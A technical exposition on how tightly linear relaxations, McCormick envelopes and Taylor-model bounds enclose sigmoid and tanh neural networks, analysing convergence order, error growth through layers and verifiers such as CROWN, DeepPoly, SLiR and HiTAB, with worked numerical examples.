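M depends on the interval, but it has a maximum over the whole real line. With s = σ(x), the second derivative of the sigmoid is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). It is largest in absolute value when s = (3 ± √3)/6, where s(1 − s) = 1/6 and |1 − 2s| = 1/√3. The maximum is therefore 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. The corresponding inputs are ±log((3 + √3)/(3 − √3)), about ±1.32. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also bounds the sigmoid's derivative with lines, and it uses these two points because they are the derivative's inflection points.

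For tanh, with t = tanh(x), the second derivative is −2t(1 − t²). Its absolute value peaks at t = ±1/√3, or x ≈ ±0.66, where it equals 4/(3√3), about 0.77. This is exactly eight times the sigmoid's maximum because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Rescaling the weights and biases turns either kind of network into the other, so the factor of eight does not make sigmoid networks easier to verify.

The table compares five lines on two intervals near the point where tanh bends most. The second interval is half as wide as the first.

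| Line on tanh | Largest gap on [0.6, 0.8] | Largest gap on [0.65, 0.75] |
|---|---|---|
| Chord (below) | 0.0038 | 0.0010 |
| Tangent at the midpoint (above) | 0.0038 | 0.0010 |
| Tangent at the right end (above) | 0.0152 | 0.0038 |
| Line of slope 1 through the left end (above) | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| Constant tanh(u) (above) | 0.127 | 0.063 |

Halving the width divides the gap by about four for the chord and the tangents, as expected for order two, but only by two for the last two lines. The formula Mw²/8 gives a gap of 0.00385 for the chord on the first interval, close to the actual 0.00382.

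Where tanh is nearly flat, M is much smaller, so the gap is smaller but the order is still two. At x = 3 the second derivative is about 0.02 in size, so the gap on a short interval there is about 40 times smaller than on one of the same width near 0.66.

### Third order at the inflection point

The second derivative is zero at x = 0. For tanh, |g″(x)| is at most 2|x|, so M is at most 2w on any interval containing zero, and a bound such as Mw²/2 is at most w³.

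On an interval [−h, h] the leading constant is easy to find. For small x, tanh(x) is close to x − x³/3, so the difference between CROWN's upper line and the curve is close to a cubic polynomial. It is zero at the left end and has a double zero at the tangent point d:

(1/3)(x + h)(x − d)².

Because x − x³/3 has no x² term, d = h/2. CROWN's largest gap is then h³/6, or w³/48. DeepPoly's upper line differs from the cubic by (1/3)(x + 2h)(x − h)², which reaches 4h³/3, or w³/6, at the left end. DeepPoly's gap is eight times CROWN's, but both shrink by a factor of about eight whenever the interval halves.

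The pointwise order of these rules is still two, because the definition requires a single prefactor and exponent that work on every interval, and the general limit of two for smooth functions applies on intervals away from zero.

Third-order behaviour seldom lasts in practice. As a verifier shrinks an input box towards a point, each pre-activation interval shrinks towards the neuron's pre-activation at that point, which is rarely exactly zero. If that value is 0.01, the gap falls almost in proportion to w³ while the interval is much wider than 0.02, and to w² once the interval is much narrower. A log-log plot of error against width can therefore have a slope between two and three over a range of widths, even though the order is two.

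### The envelope of tanh

*Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2018) derives the envelopes of tanh for use with McCormick's rules. On an interval containing zero, the concave envelope follows CROWN's upper line from the left end to the tangent point d. Beyond d, the envelope follows the curve itself, while CROWN's line rises away from it. But on a short interval [−h, h] of width w = 2h, the largest gap is about w³/48 for both, because CROWN's line is as far from the curve near x = −h/2 as at the right end.

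The paper also proves that the slope of each envelope is Lipschitz, with constants 2·sinh|l| and 2·sinh|u|. These grow quickly as the interval widens, but the constant 4/(3√3) works on every interval because the envelope consists of pieces of tanh and straight lines joined without a kink. Since this bound is the same for every interval, tangents at the edge of the interval keep order two. Khan's example of a tangent that loses an order used a relaxation with a kink.

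Some solvers have no built-in tanh and must build it from exponentials. McCormick's rules still give order two, but the relaxation is looser. The paper tests this on a small network with three inputs that models a fermentation process. Its solver needed 57 iterations with the envelopes, 789 with the formula 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1), and more than 60 million with the textbook formula (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)). All three relaxations have the same guaranteed order, so the order doesn't explain the difference.

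### When a line keeps order two

One short argument covers all of the rules above. Suppose a line touches the curve at a point p and its slope equals g′(r) for some r in the interval. Its gap at x is the accumulated difference in slope between p and x:

|∫ from p to x of (g′(r) − g′(t)) dt| ≤ M · ∫ from l to u of |r − t| dt ≤ Mw²/2.

Tangents satisfy the condition. The chord also does, by the mean value theorem, and DeepPoly's lines do because their slope is the curve's slope at one endpoint.

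The line need not match the curve this exactly. If at some point p its slope differs from g′(p) by at most A·w and its height differs from g(p) by at most B·w², then the gap is at most (A + B + M/2)·w² everywhere on the interval.

The condition on the slope is also necessary. If a valid upper line is at most τw² above the curve at both ends of the interval, its slope differs from the chord's by at most τw. The chord's slope equals the curve's slope at some point in the interval, so the line's slope is within (τ + M)·w of the curve's slope throughout the interval.

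The line of slope 1 in the table touches tanh at the left end but violates the slope condition. The slope of tanh near x = 0.7 is about 0.63, and the difference of 0.37 does not shrink with the interval, so the gap at the right end is about 0.37w.

Rounding can break the contact condition. On very short intervals, a line computed in floating point may cross the curve it should bound. Singh and colleagues found that this happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects such cases and uses the constants g(l) and g(u) instead, which have pointwise order one. The guarantee of order two therefore holds in exact arithmetic, but an implementation can lose it on the smallest boxes.

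### Optimised slopes

Recent verifiers adjust the lines of all neurons together by gradient descent to obtain the best bound on the network's output. This is safe only if every line that the optimiser tries is valid. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, guarantee this by choosing a slope m first and then shifting the line until it touches the curve. The upper line is mx + b, with

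b = max over x in [l, u] of (g(x) − mx).

For tanh and a slope m between 0 and 1, the maximum is at l, at u, or at one of the points ±artanh(√(1 − m)), where the curve has slope m. The verifier only has to evaluate these candidates and keep the largest value.

The shift makes the contact exact for any slope, but it does not enforce the slope condition, as the line of slope 1 shows. The method, called SLiR, therefore restricts the upper line to slopes that occur on the concave envelope, and restricts the lower line similarly. Kern and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the bounds, since for any line with a slope outside the range there is a better one with a slope inside it. For sigmoid and tanh, every slope of the envelope is also a slope of the curve somewhere in the interval. The gap is therefore at most Mw²/2 for any slope the optimiser chooses, so the bounds keep order two.

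SLiR recomputes the permitted range whenever a pre-activation interval tightens. In branch and bound, a verifier that reused the slopes of a large box on its smaller parts, without adjusting them to the new intervals, could have only first-order convergence.

The permitted slopes span at most Mw, so choosing among them changes the gap by an amount proportional to w². Optimisation can therefore improve the prefactor but not the order, though the improvement can still matter a great deal at a given box size. Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN that also optimises its lines, on 100 handwritten digits, using networks with six layers of 500 neurons. On the tanh network, α-CROWN verified 10 images with its initial lines and 20 after optimisation, while SLiR verified 16 and 21. On the sigmoid network, α-CROWN went from 27 to 33 and SLiR from 29 to 33. SLiR's better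 starting lines made little difference after optimisation.

For activation functions without a convenient formula for the candidate points, SLiR first encloses the function between two piecewise linear functions built to a target accuracy. The lines then touch these piecewise linear functions instead of the curve. If the target accuracy stays fixed while the boxes shrink, the contact error does not fall like w², and the gap eventually stops shrinking. When Kern and colleagues used this variant on the sigmoid network, it verified 31 images after optimisation instead of 33.

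### Two cases of order one

The constants g(l) and g(u) give a neuron's exact range, but they have pointwise order one because they fail the slope condition. A constant has slope zero, while the curve's slope is positive and does not change as the interval shrinks. Using a different line fixes this. DeepPoly stores the constants alongside its lines, so it keeps each neuron's exact range over [l, u] and still has order two for sums of neurons.

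For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, no pair of bounding lines has order above one, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink and no single slope is close to both. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the tightest upper line as the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is |l|u/(u − l) above the ReLU at zero. The lower line is αx, with any α between 0 and 1, and its largest gap from the ReLU is the greater of α|l| and (1 − α)u.

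On a centred interval, the largest gap is w/4 with α = ½ and w/2 with α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN and DeepPoly nevertheless use 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. With α = 1, the lower line falls to l at the left end even though a ReLU is never negative. The computed range is then wrong by |l|, so the Hausdorff error also shrinks only in proportion to w.

### What "tightest" means

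Papers on linear bounds often call their lines tight or tightest, but define these terms differently. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) defines an upper line as tight if the area beneath it is as small as possible. The area under a straight line over an interval of width w is w times the line's height at the midpoint, so this definition selects the valid line that is lowest there. That line is the midpoint tangent on a concave interval and CROWN's upper line on an interval centred at zero. Paulsen and Wang would prefer to minimise the width of the network's output range, but they consider this impractical because it involves every neuron at once.

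Another verifier, DeepCert, uses the tangent parallel to the chord on intervals where the curve bends only one way. This line has equal gaps at the two ends, which minimises the largest gap. The two criteria give nearly the same line on short intervals. For example, on [0.6, 0.8] the parallel tangent touches tanh at 0.6997 instead of the midpoint, 0.7. In both cases the gap approaches Mw²/8 as the interval shrinks, and no upper line can have a smaller prefactor in that limit. An endpoint tangent has a prefactor of M/2, so the choice of tangent changes the gap by at most a factor of four, or the interval width allowed for a given gap by at most a factor of two.

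Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested whether either criterion leads to better verification. On 20 sigmoid networks, they measured how large a perturbation each verifier could prove harmless, averaged over 100 images. VeriNet, which minimises area, did best on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, usually by a small margin.

Their own definition requires the upper line to pass through the right end of the curve and the lower line through the left end, then chooses the lines with the smallest area between them. The lines therefore give each neuron's exact range but leave a larger gap elsewhere. On an interval where the curve is concave, the upper line is the tangent at the right end.

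The running example, f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5), shows how much the choice of tangent can affect the box width needed to prove f < 0.93. On a box centred at the peak, the midpoint tangents of the two neurons have equal slopes, which cancel in the difference. The upper bound is then the true maximum, so a single box of width 1 is enough. With endpoint tangents, the bound is too high by about 0.18w² on a box of width w, so the box must be narrower than about 0.17. Exact constant bounds require a width below 0.0073.

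Adding the two neurons instead of subtracting one from the other reverses the ranking. Both neurons reach their maximum at the right end of the box, where the endpoint tangent and the chord are exact, so the bound on the sum is also exact. Midpoint tangents overshoot by about 0.09w².

The word "provably" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about networks that behave like this sum. The theorem assumes that all weights after the first layer are non-negative and that each input's first-layer weights have the same sign. All neurons then reach their maxima at the same corner of the box, and endpoint lines give the best possible bound on every output. But verifiers don't need relaxations to bound these outputs, because evaluating the network at two corners gives the exact range of each one.

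For other networks, the paper defines "network-wise tightest" lines as the lines that give the best final bounds on the outputs, and shows that finding them is in general a non-convex optimisation problem. These lines can be far from the tightest at each neuron, as a small example shows. Two sigmoid neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the property holds if a certain output is positive. Area-minimising lines give a lower bound of −0.079 on that output, so the proof fails. Endpoint tangents enclose about six times as much area but give a lower bound of 0.177, which proves the property. Optimising the lines for the output itself gives 0.307, with area-minimising lines for some bounds and endpoint tangents for others.

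## Order and constants through the layers of a network

For a single sigmoid or tanh neuron, the gap left by the usual linear bounds is at most a constant times the squared width of the pre-activation interval. In a deeper layer, the verifier bounds a neuron's input using only the bounds on the previous layer, so each layer passes on the earlier error and adds its own. A short recursion for this error gives both an order and a prefactor for the whole network.

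### The error added by one layer

*Closing the Loop* notes that linear bounds are exact at affine layers and inexact only at nonlinearities. The pre-activations of the first hidden layer are therefore known exactly as functions of the input.

For layer k, let d_k be the largest gap between any neuron's pre-activation and its upper or lower linear bound, over all inputs in the box. Let T_k be the width of the widest pre-activation interval in the layer. Let ‖W_k‖ be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron in the layer.

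Take a neuron with pre-activation z(x) and linear upper bound U(x). Above the activation function g lies a line s·z + t, whose slope s is between 0 and some constant S. Since s is not negative, replacing z by the larger U keeps the bound valid:

g(z) ≤ s·z + t ≤ s·U + t.

The total gap splits into an inherited part and a new part:

(s·U + t) − g(z) = s·(U − z) + (s·z + t − g(z)) ≤ S·d_k + κ·T_k².

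Under the usual rules, every line has the slope of the curve at some point, so S is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for sigmoid. The constant κ is at most M/2, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For the chord and the midpoint tangent, κ is M/8 on an interval where the curve bends only one way.

The next layer forms weighted sums, using upper bounds where the weight is positive and lower bounds where it is negative. Its error is therefore at most

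d_{k+1} ≤ ‖W_{k+1}‖ · (S·d_k + κ·T_k²), starting from d_1 = 0.

If every pre-activation interval is at most a constant times w wide, the new term is at most a constant times w². If d_k is also at most a constant times w², then so is d_{k+1}. The convergence order therefore remains two through any fixed number of layers. This agrees with the pointwise composition theorem of Bompadre and Mitsos, and the recursion adds explicit constants for a network.

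### The running example on two boxes

The example f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5) has one hidden layer. A verifier that splits its input interval at 0 must bound f on boxes such as [0, 0.2], where f reaches its maximum of 0.9242 at the left endpoint.

On this box the first neuron's pre-activation interval is [0.5, 0.7], and the tangent at 0.6 has slope 0.712. The second neuron's interval is [−0.5, −0.3], and its lower line, the tangent at −0.4, has slope 0.856. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a line that equals 0.917 at x = 0.1 and has slope −0.144, so its maximum on the box is 0.9314, at x = 0.

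Interval bounds instead add the largest value of each term, which gives tanh(0.7) + tanh(0.5), or 1.066.

| Method | Upper bound on [0, 0.2] | Overshoot | Upper bound on [0, 0.1] | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.066 | 0.142 | 0.999 | 0.075 |
| Interval bounds on the derivative | 0.945 | 0.021 | 0.9296 | 0.0054 |
| Midpoint tangents | 0.9314 | 0.0072 | 0.9260 | 0.0018 |

Halving the width of the box roughly halves the overshoot of the interval bounds and quarters that of the tangents. The verifier can prove f < 0.93 with tangents on [0, 0.1] but not on [0, 0.2], and it can't prove this on either box with interval bounds.

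With ‖W_1‖ = 1, ‖W_2‖ = 2 and κ = 0.096, the recursion bounds the tangents' error by 0.19w². This bound is 0.0077 on the first box and 0.0019 on the second, only slightly more than the actual overshoots.

The middle row of the table shows that interval arithmetic can reach order two if it is applied to the derivative. The verifier computes an interval D that contains the derivative everywhere on the box. For any x in the box, f(x) − f(c) is then some number in D times (x − c), where c is the centre. The error in D is proportional to w, and x − c is at most w/2 in size, so their product has order two. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) gives the same order for interval methods based on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives.

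### Growth of the prefactor with depth

To turn the recursion into a formula, the verifier needs a bound on the widths T_k. Interval arithmetic supplies one. Each first-layer interval has a width of at most ‖W_1‖·w, and an activation function stretches an interval by at most the factor S, so

T_{k+1} ≤ ‖W_{k+1}‖ · S · T_k.

The widths are therefore proportional to w, and the constant is a product of weight norms. The recursion squares these widths, so the prefactor contains squared norms.

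For a tanh network with K hidden layers in which every norm equals R, unrolling the recursion gives an output error of at most

κ · (R^(K+2) + R^(K+3) + … + R^(2K+1)) · w².

If R is above one, the last term dominates, and each additional layer multiplies it by R². A norm can easily exceed one. For example, if a neuron has 100 incoming weights of average size 0.1, their sizes sum to 10. S is only 1/4 in a sigmoid network, but to compute the same function as a tanh network, a sigmoid network needs weights four times as large between hidden layers, so the growth is the same.

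With six hidden layers, R = 3 and κ = M/2, the prefactor is about 920,000. Apart from a constant, the network's output is a weighted sum of numbers between −1 and 1, and it always stays within a range of width 6. The recursion's bound falls below 6 only on boxes narrower than about 0.0026. On wider boxes, it gives no information, although the order is two.

Part of this growth is real. Suppose that each of the six layers has a single neuron, that all weights are 3, and that the biases put every pre-activation at 0.66 for some input x₀. At 0.66 tanh bends most, with a second derivative of −0.77 and a slope of 2/3. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the network at x₀ is a sum of one contribution from each neuron:

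(slopes after the neuron) × (the neuron's second derivative) × (slopes before the neuron)²,

where the slopes include the weights. The recursion has the same structure. All six contributions are negative here, and they add up to about −42,000. A straight line below a function with this curvature must leave a gap of about 42,000·w²/8 at the middle of a small box around x₀. No choice of lines can therefore bring the prefactor below about 5,200 for this network.

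The recursion gives 920,000, which is still about 175 times as large. A factor of four comes from using M/2 instead of M/8. The rest comes from combining the largest slope of tanh, at 0, with its largest curvature, at 0.66.

The recursion can overestimate the error more in wider networks. The norm adds up the sizes of the weights and ignores their signs, so it doesn't account for cancellation between neurons. The recursion also treats every neuron as if it passed on the full error it received, while a tanh neuron with a pre-activation near 3 passes on only about 1% of it. This kind of calculation proves that the order is two and that the prefactor is finite, but it gives no lower bound on the error of a particular trained network, which could be many orders of magnitude smaller than the calculated bound.

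### What crude pre-activation intervals cost

The verifier needs pre-activation intervals to choose its lines. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) lists two ways to compute them for CROWN, which are interval propagation and applying CROWN to each hidden layer in turn. Applying CROWN takes more computation. Interval propagation has only order one, but by the pointwise composition theorem this is enough for the relaxation to keep order two.

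Interval arithmetic takes less computation, but it can give a second hidden layer much wider input bounds than necessary. Suppose the second layer is a single tanh neuron that receives f, so that the network computes tanh(f(x)). On [0, 0.2], f varies between 0.896 and 0.924, but interval arithmetic gives the pre-activation interval [0.753, 1.066], which is eleven times as wide.

On the wide interval, the chord lies well below tanh in the region that f reaches. The resulting lower bound on the output is too low by 0.0084 on [0, 0.2] and by 0.0021 on [0, 0.1], so the error still falls by a factor of four. If the verifier instead takes the pre-activation interval from the linear bounds on f, the lower bound is exact on both boxes, because the minimum lies at a corner where all the chords touch their curves. The upper bound on [0, 0.2] is too high by about 0.0035 in either case, because the midpoint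 of the crude interval happens to be close to the true values of f.

Interval propagation all the way to the output stays at order one, because it replaces the lines by constants, and later layers cannot undo the loss. Its lower bound is too low by 0.077 on the first box and 0.038 on the second.

*Tighter McCormick Relaxations through Subgradient Propagation* (Najman and Mitsos, 2017) describes an intermediate method that uses relaxations the solver has already computed. At each intermediate step of a formula, the method draws a tangent plane to the relaxation, finds the plane's extreme values at the corners of the box, and keeps the result wherever it improves on interval arithmetic. For z − z² on [−0.5, 1], the true range is [−0.75, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1], and tangents at the midpoint reduce this to [−0.75, 0.5625]. The method isn't guaranteed to improve the bounds,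 since a tangent can be worse than a constant on a wide box.

### Forward and backward substitution

The recursion propagates bounds forwards, but CROWN and DeepPoly work backwards. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes both approaches. In forward propagation, the verifier bounds every neuron in terms of the network's input, layer by layer. In backward propagation, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with one of its bounding lines, and repeats this through the earlier layers until only the input remains.

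With one hidden layer the two methods give the same result. With more layers, backward substitution can exploit cancellation. Suppose that two neurons in the second hidden layer both receive f, and that the output subtracts one from the other. Bounding the output from above requires the upper line of the first neuron, with slope s, and the lower line of the second, with slope s′. If U and L are the upper and lower linear bounds on f, the forward method arrives at

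s·U − s′·L + constant.

The backward method first collects the coefficient of f, which is s − s′. It then uses U if this coefficient is positive and L if it is negative. The forward bound exceeds the backward one by min(s, s′)·(U − L), which is never negative.

The same comparison works for any number of neurons. The forward method multiplies U by the sum of a neuron's positive coefficients and L by the sum of its negative ones, while the backward method first lets positive and negative coefficients cancel. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that backward substitution is at least as tight at every input in the box if both methods use the same lines. The recursion therefore also holds for backward substitution, and its prefactor is still an upper limit.

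The condition about the lines is necessary because a verifier that also computes its pre-activation intervals backwards gets narrower intervals and so draws different lines. A tangent at the midpoint of a narrower interval can be higher at some inputs than the old tangent, so the argument no longer guarantees an improvement on every box. In practice the improvement is common. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) gives a worked example in which backward bounds are tighter than both forward and interval bounds, even when they reuse the forward method's intermediate results.

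Backward substitution still accumulates error, because it fixes one line per neuron regardless of where in the box the output is extreme. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) presents a way to estimate this error and minimise it during the substitution. This can lower the prefactor but cannot raise the pointwise order above two.

### McCormick relaxations of networks

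Global optimisation uses nearly the same construction, with curved relaxations in place of lines. In *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, Schweidtmann and Mitsos minimise functions that contain trained tanh networks. They apply McCormick's rules through the network from input to output, using the envelope of tanh at each neuron, so the solver has only the network's inputs as variables to branch on. General-purpose solvers treat every neuron's output as a separate variable, linked to the others by equations, and may have to divide the ranges of all these variables.

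For a network with two inputs and 47 hidden neurons, this reduced the problem from 101 variables and 99 equations to two variables and no equations. The solver took 84 seconds and one iteration with all the variables, and 0.44 seconds and 207 iterations with two.

The recursion also applies here, because the envelope of tanh has a slope of at most 1 and a gap of at most a constant times T_k². *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber, 2022) derives envelopes for further activations and tests their convergence numerically on networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons and random weights, shrinking the input interval from [−0.1, 0.1] to [−0.0001, 0.0001]. For most of the activations, it reports quadratic convergence in both the largest distance between the lower and upper relaxations and the width of the computed output range.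 The distance result is good evidence of pointwise order two, but the width result is harder to interpret because the width includes the function's true range, which normally shrinks only in proportion to the box.

Their benchmark of 100 small random networks illustrates how much the prefactor can matter. If the solver builds the SiLU activation, x·σ(x), from its formula, McCormick's rules already guarantee a relaxation of order two. Replacing that relaxation with the envelope still raised the number of problems solved within 15 minutes from 78 to 91 and cut the typical solution time from about 37 seconds to 5.

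On a box of inputs, a neuron with several inputs, such as tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), can have a tighter relaxation than the one obtained by taking the envelope of tanh alone and inserting the weighted sum. Carrasco and Muñoz give a method for computing this tighter relaxation for S-shaped activations in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024).

Witte, Lüthje and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks*, tested whether this helps a solver. With one hidden layer and both inputs between −2 and 2, the relaxation of the network became visibly tighter near the corners of the box. With three hidden layers on the same box, the two relaxations differed by less than 1% and were almost flat. The pre-activation intervals of the deeper layers were so wide that tanh was saturated at both ends, so a better envelope could improve little.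 The difference returned when the inputs ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1.

Tightening the pre-activation intervals, which Witte and colleagues did with Najman and Mitsos's tangent method, had a much larger effect. It changed nothing in a network with one hidden layer, where the inputs are independent and interval arithmetic already gives exact pre-activation ranges. It helped from the second hidden layer on, and for the deepest network, with six layers of 20 neurons, it cut iterations and computing time by up to two orders of magnitude. With the tighter intervals, the simpler activation envelopes outperformed the neuron envelopes because they keep the weighted sum as a separate step whose range the solver can tighten.

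These results help explain why computing times in earlier work by Schweidtmann and Mitsos grew roughly exponentially as the number of layers increased from one to six. The recursion allows for such growth, but it cannot separate the effect of the network's curvature from that of loose intervals. The savings from tighter intervals suggest that much of the computing time was avoidable in deep networks of this size.

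## Whether Taylor-based bounds reach order three

Linear bounds, McCormick relaxations and envelopes all stop at pointwise order two on smooth networks. The proof of that limit relies on the upper function being concave and the lower one convex. An upper function that can curve either way escapes it. With one input, for example, let c be the centre of the box, let L be a Lipschitz constant of f″, and take

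u(x) = f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + ½f″(c)(x − c)² + (L/6)|x − c|³.

By Taylor's theorem, u is never below f and exceeds it by at most (L/3)|x − c|³, so the pointwise order is three. To get a number to compare with its threshold, a verifier has to maximise u over the box. Unlike a concave function, u may have local maxima that are not global, and a search can stop at one of them. This hardly matters with one input, but with many inputs, whether the final bound keeps order three depends on how the verifier maximises u.

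### Taylor models

A Taylor model of f on a box consists of a polynomial of degree q and an interval that contains the difference between f and the polynomial. A program builds it one operation at a time, adding and multiplying the polynomials and moving terms above degree q into the interval. According to *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002), Lanford invented the technique around 1980, and Berz and his group popularised it from 1996.

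*Convergence analysis of Taylor models and McCormick-Taylor models* (Bompadre, Mitsos and Chachuat, 2012) proves that a Taylor model of degree q has convergence order at least q + 1 under mild assumptions, and gives examples in which the order is exactly q + 1. Replacing the interval bound on the remainder with McCormick relaxations can tighten the bounds but does not raise the guaranteed order.

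A quadratic polynomial should therefore be enough for order three if the verifier can find the polynomial's exact range, as the theorem assumes. Neumaier points out that evaluating the polynomial in interval arithmetic instead brings the order back to two. He also cites Kreinovich's result that bounding a range over a box of width ε to within a constant times ε² is NP-hard, so no simple method is likely to achieve order three in every case.

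The maximum of a quadratic polynomial over a box can be computed exactly, but this can be slow. At the maximum, each variable is at the lower end of its range, at the upper end, or strictly between them with a zero derivative. Each combination gives a system of linear equations, so with n variables the program solves at most 3^n systems. That is 729 systems per box for the six inputs of the quadrotor controller, and about 10^374 for an image with 784 pixels.

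Makino and Berz (2005), in *Range Bounding with Taylor Models for Global Optimization*, describe two methods that need less computation, both stated for minimisation. The linear dominated bounder uses the linear part of the polynomial to locate the minimum. If the nonlinear terms can change the value by at most d, and the linear coefficient of a variable is b, the minimum lies within d/|b| of the end of that variable's range where the linear part is smallest. The program cuts off the rest of the box and repeats. The quadratic fast bounder applies where the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive definite, as it is near a typical interior minimum. It finds the approximate minimum x₀ of the linear and quadratic terms together and splits off ½(x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀), which is never negative. The remaining linear terms also have their minimum at x₀, so bounding the two parts separately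 loses almost nothing.

On 1 + x⁵ − x⁴ over [0, 1], an optimiser with both methods needed 17 steps. One using interval bounds on the derivative, which have order two, needed 145, and one using plain interval bounds needed 12,471. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the first optimiser also used the linear dominated bounder to shrink the box in 8 of its 17 steps. Kearfott and Arazyan (2000) tried Taylor models on problems that were already difficult for their own solver, and concluded that the models may help with some of them but not all.

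### The three bounds in HiTAB

HiTAB is the method that Entesari and Fazlyab apply to the quadrotor controller. It makes one Taylor expansion of the whole network around the centre c of the box, instead of combining approximations of single neurons. Let rᵢ be half the side of the box in direction i and ρ half its diagonal. Let L₀, L₁ and L₂ be Lipschitz constants of f, of its gradient and of its Hessian. The linear part of the expansion can add at most

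G = Σᵢ rᵢ · |∂f/∂xᵢ(c)|

to the value at the centre. HiTAB computes three upper bounds and keeps the lowest:

U₀ = f(c) + L₀ρ

U₁ = f(c) + G + ½L₁ρ²

U₂ = f(c) + G + ½n·λ + L₂ρ³/6.

Here λ is the larger of zero and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix formed by multiplying each entry (i, j) of the Hessian at c by rᵢrⱼ. U₀ is the Lipschitz bound from *ReachLipBnB*, and U₁ comes from *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024).

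Entesari and Fazlyab call these the zeroth-, first- and second-order bounds, after the highest derivative each evaluates at the centre. For the first two, the convergence order is one higher than the order in the name. U₀ has convergence order one. U₁ has order two, because f differs from its linear expansion by at most ½L₁ρ² in either direction, so U₁ overshoots the true maximum by at most L₁ρ². From this pattern, one would expect U₂ to have order three.

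### Where the constants come from

Automatic differentiation gives the gradient and Hessian at a single point. The constants must hold throughout the region, so the verifier has to derive them from the weights.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, gave the first provable curvature bounds for deep networks. They write the Hessian as a sum with one term for each hidden layer:

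Jᵀ · diag(second derivative of each neuron × sensitivity of the output to that neuron) · J,

where J is the Jacobian of the layer's pre-activations with respect to the input. This extends the single-neuron formula of the previous section to layers of any width. Bounding each factor bounds the Hessian. The resulting bounds can be very large on ordinarily trained networks, especially deep ones, so Singla and Feizi also add the curvature bound as a penalty during training.

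Sharifi and Fazlyab compute such bounds for a particular region. With one hidden layer, J is the first weight matrix, and only the neurons' second derivatives depend on the input. Replacing each second derivative with its range over the neuron's pre-activation interval gives lower and upper bounds on the Hessian. For the running example f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5) on [0, 0.2], the bounds on f″ are −1.50 and −1.26, while its true range is from −1.45 to −1.30. The upper bound is negative, which proves that f is concave on this box.

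For deeper networks, Sharifi and Fazlyab bound only the norm of the Hessian, using Lipschitz constants of the parts of the network before and after each layer. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives such constants, but ignores cancellation between weights. To account for some of this cancellation, they split an activation whose slope lies between 0 and β into a linear function of slope β/2 and a remainder whose slope lies between −β/2 and β/2. The linear parts of successive layers can then be multiplied as matrices, which lets weights cancel. The resulting constant is never larger than the product of norms, but it can be only slightly smaller. In one two-neuron example, it falls from 6.22 to 6.09.

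Another approach follows the layers one at a time. If F is a layer and a is the network before it, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove in essence that

L₁(F∘a) ≤ L₀(F)·L₁(a) + L₁(F)·L₀(a)².

HiTAB extends this rule to L₂. The one-variable chain rule for third derivatives shows the structure:

(F∘a)‴ = F‴(a)·(a′)³ + 3F″(a)·a′·a″ + F′(a)·a‴.

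The theorem replaces every factor with a bound on its size and sums over the neurons of the previous layer. For tanh, the bounds on the first three derivatives are 1, 0.77 and 2. HiTAB runs this recursion only once, before the search begins.

The factor (a′)³ makes L₂ grow faster with depth than L₁. If each layer can stretch distances by a factor R > 1, adding a layer multiplies the bound on L₁ by about R² and the bound on L₂ by about R³. On a cube, U₂ is at least as tight as U₁ when ρ is at most 3(L₁ − μ)/L₂, where μ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the centre, or zero if that is negative. At these growth rates, each additional layer divides this limit on ρ by about R, so the Hessian helps only on smaller boxes.

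### The computable bound has order two

Entesari and Fazlyab describe their Taylor model as having a cubic remainder, which is correct. The upper function

f(c) + ∇f(c)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + (L₂/6)‖δ‖³, with δ = x − c,

is never more than (L₂/3)‖δ‖³ above f, so its pointwise order is three. But U₂ is not the maximum of this function. To obtain a closed formula, HiTAB maximises the linear, quadratic and cubic terms separately and adds the results, even if the terms reach their maxima at different points.

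Consider a cube with sides of 2r around a point where no partial derivative of f is zero. If r is small enough, f is monotone in every variable and has its maximum at the corner c + r·s, where s contains the signs of the partial derivatives. Then

true maximum = f(c) + G + ½r² · sᵀHs + O(r³)

U₂ = f(c) + G + ½r² · nμ + O(r³)

overshoot = ½r² · (nμ − sᵀHs) + O(r³),

where O(r³) stands for terms of at most a constant times r³. The bracket is zero only if s happens to be an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ. In general the overshoot is therefore quadratic in the width of the box, and U₂ has convergence order two.

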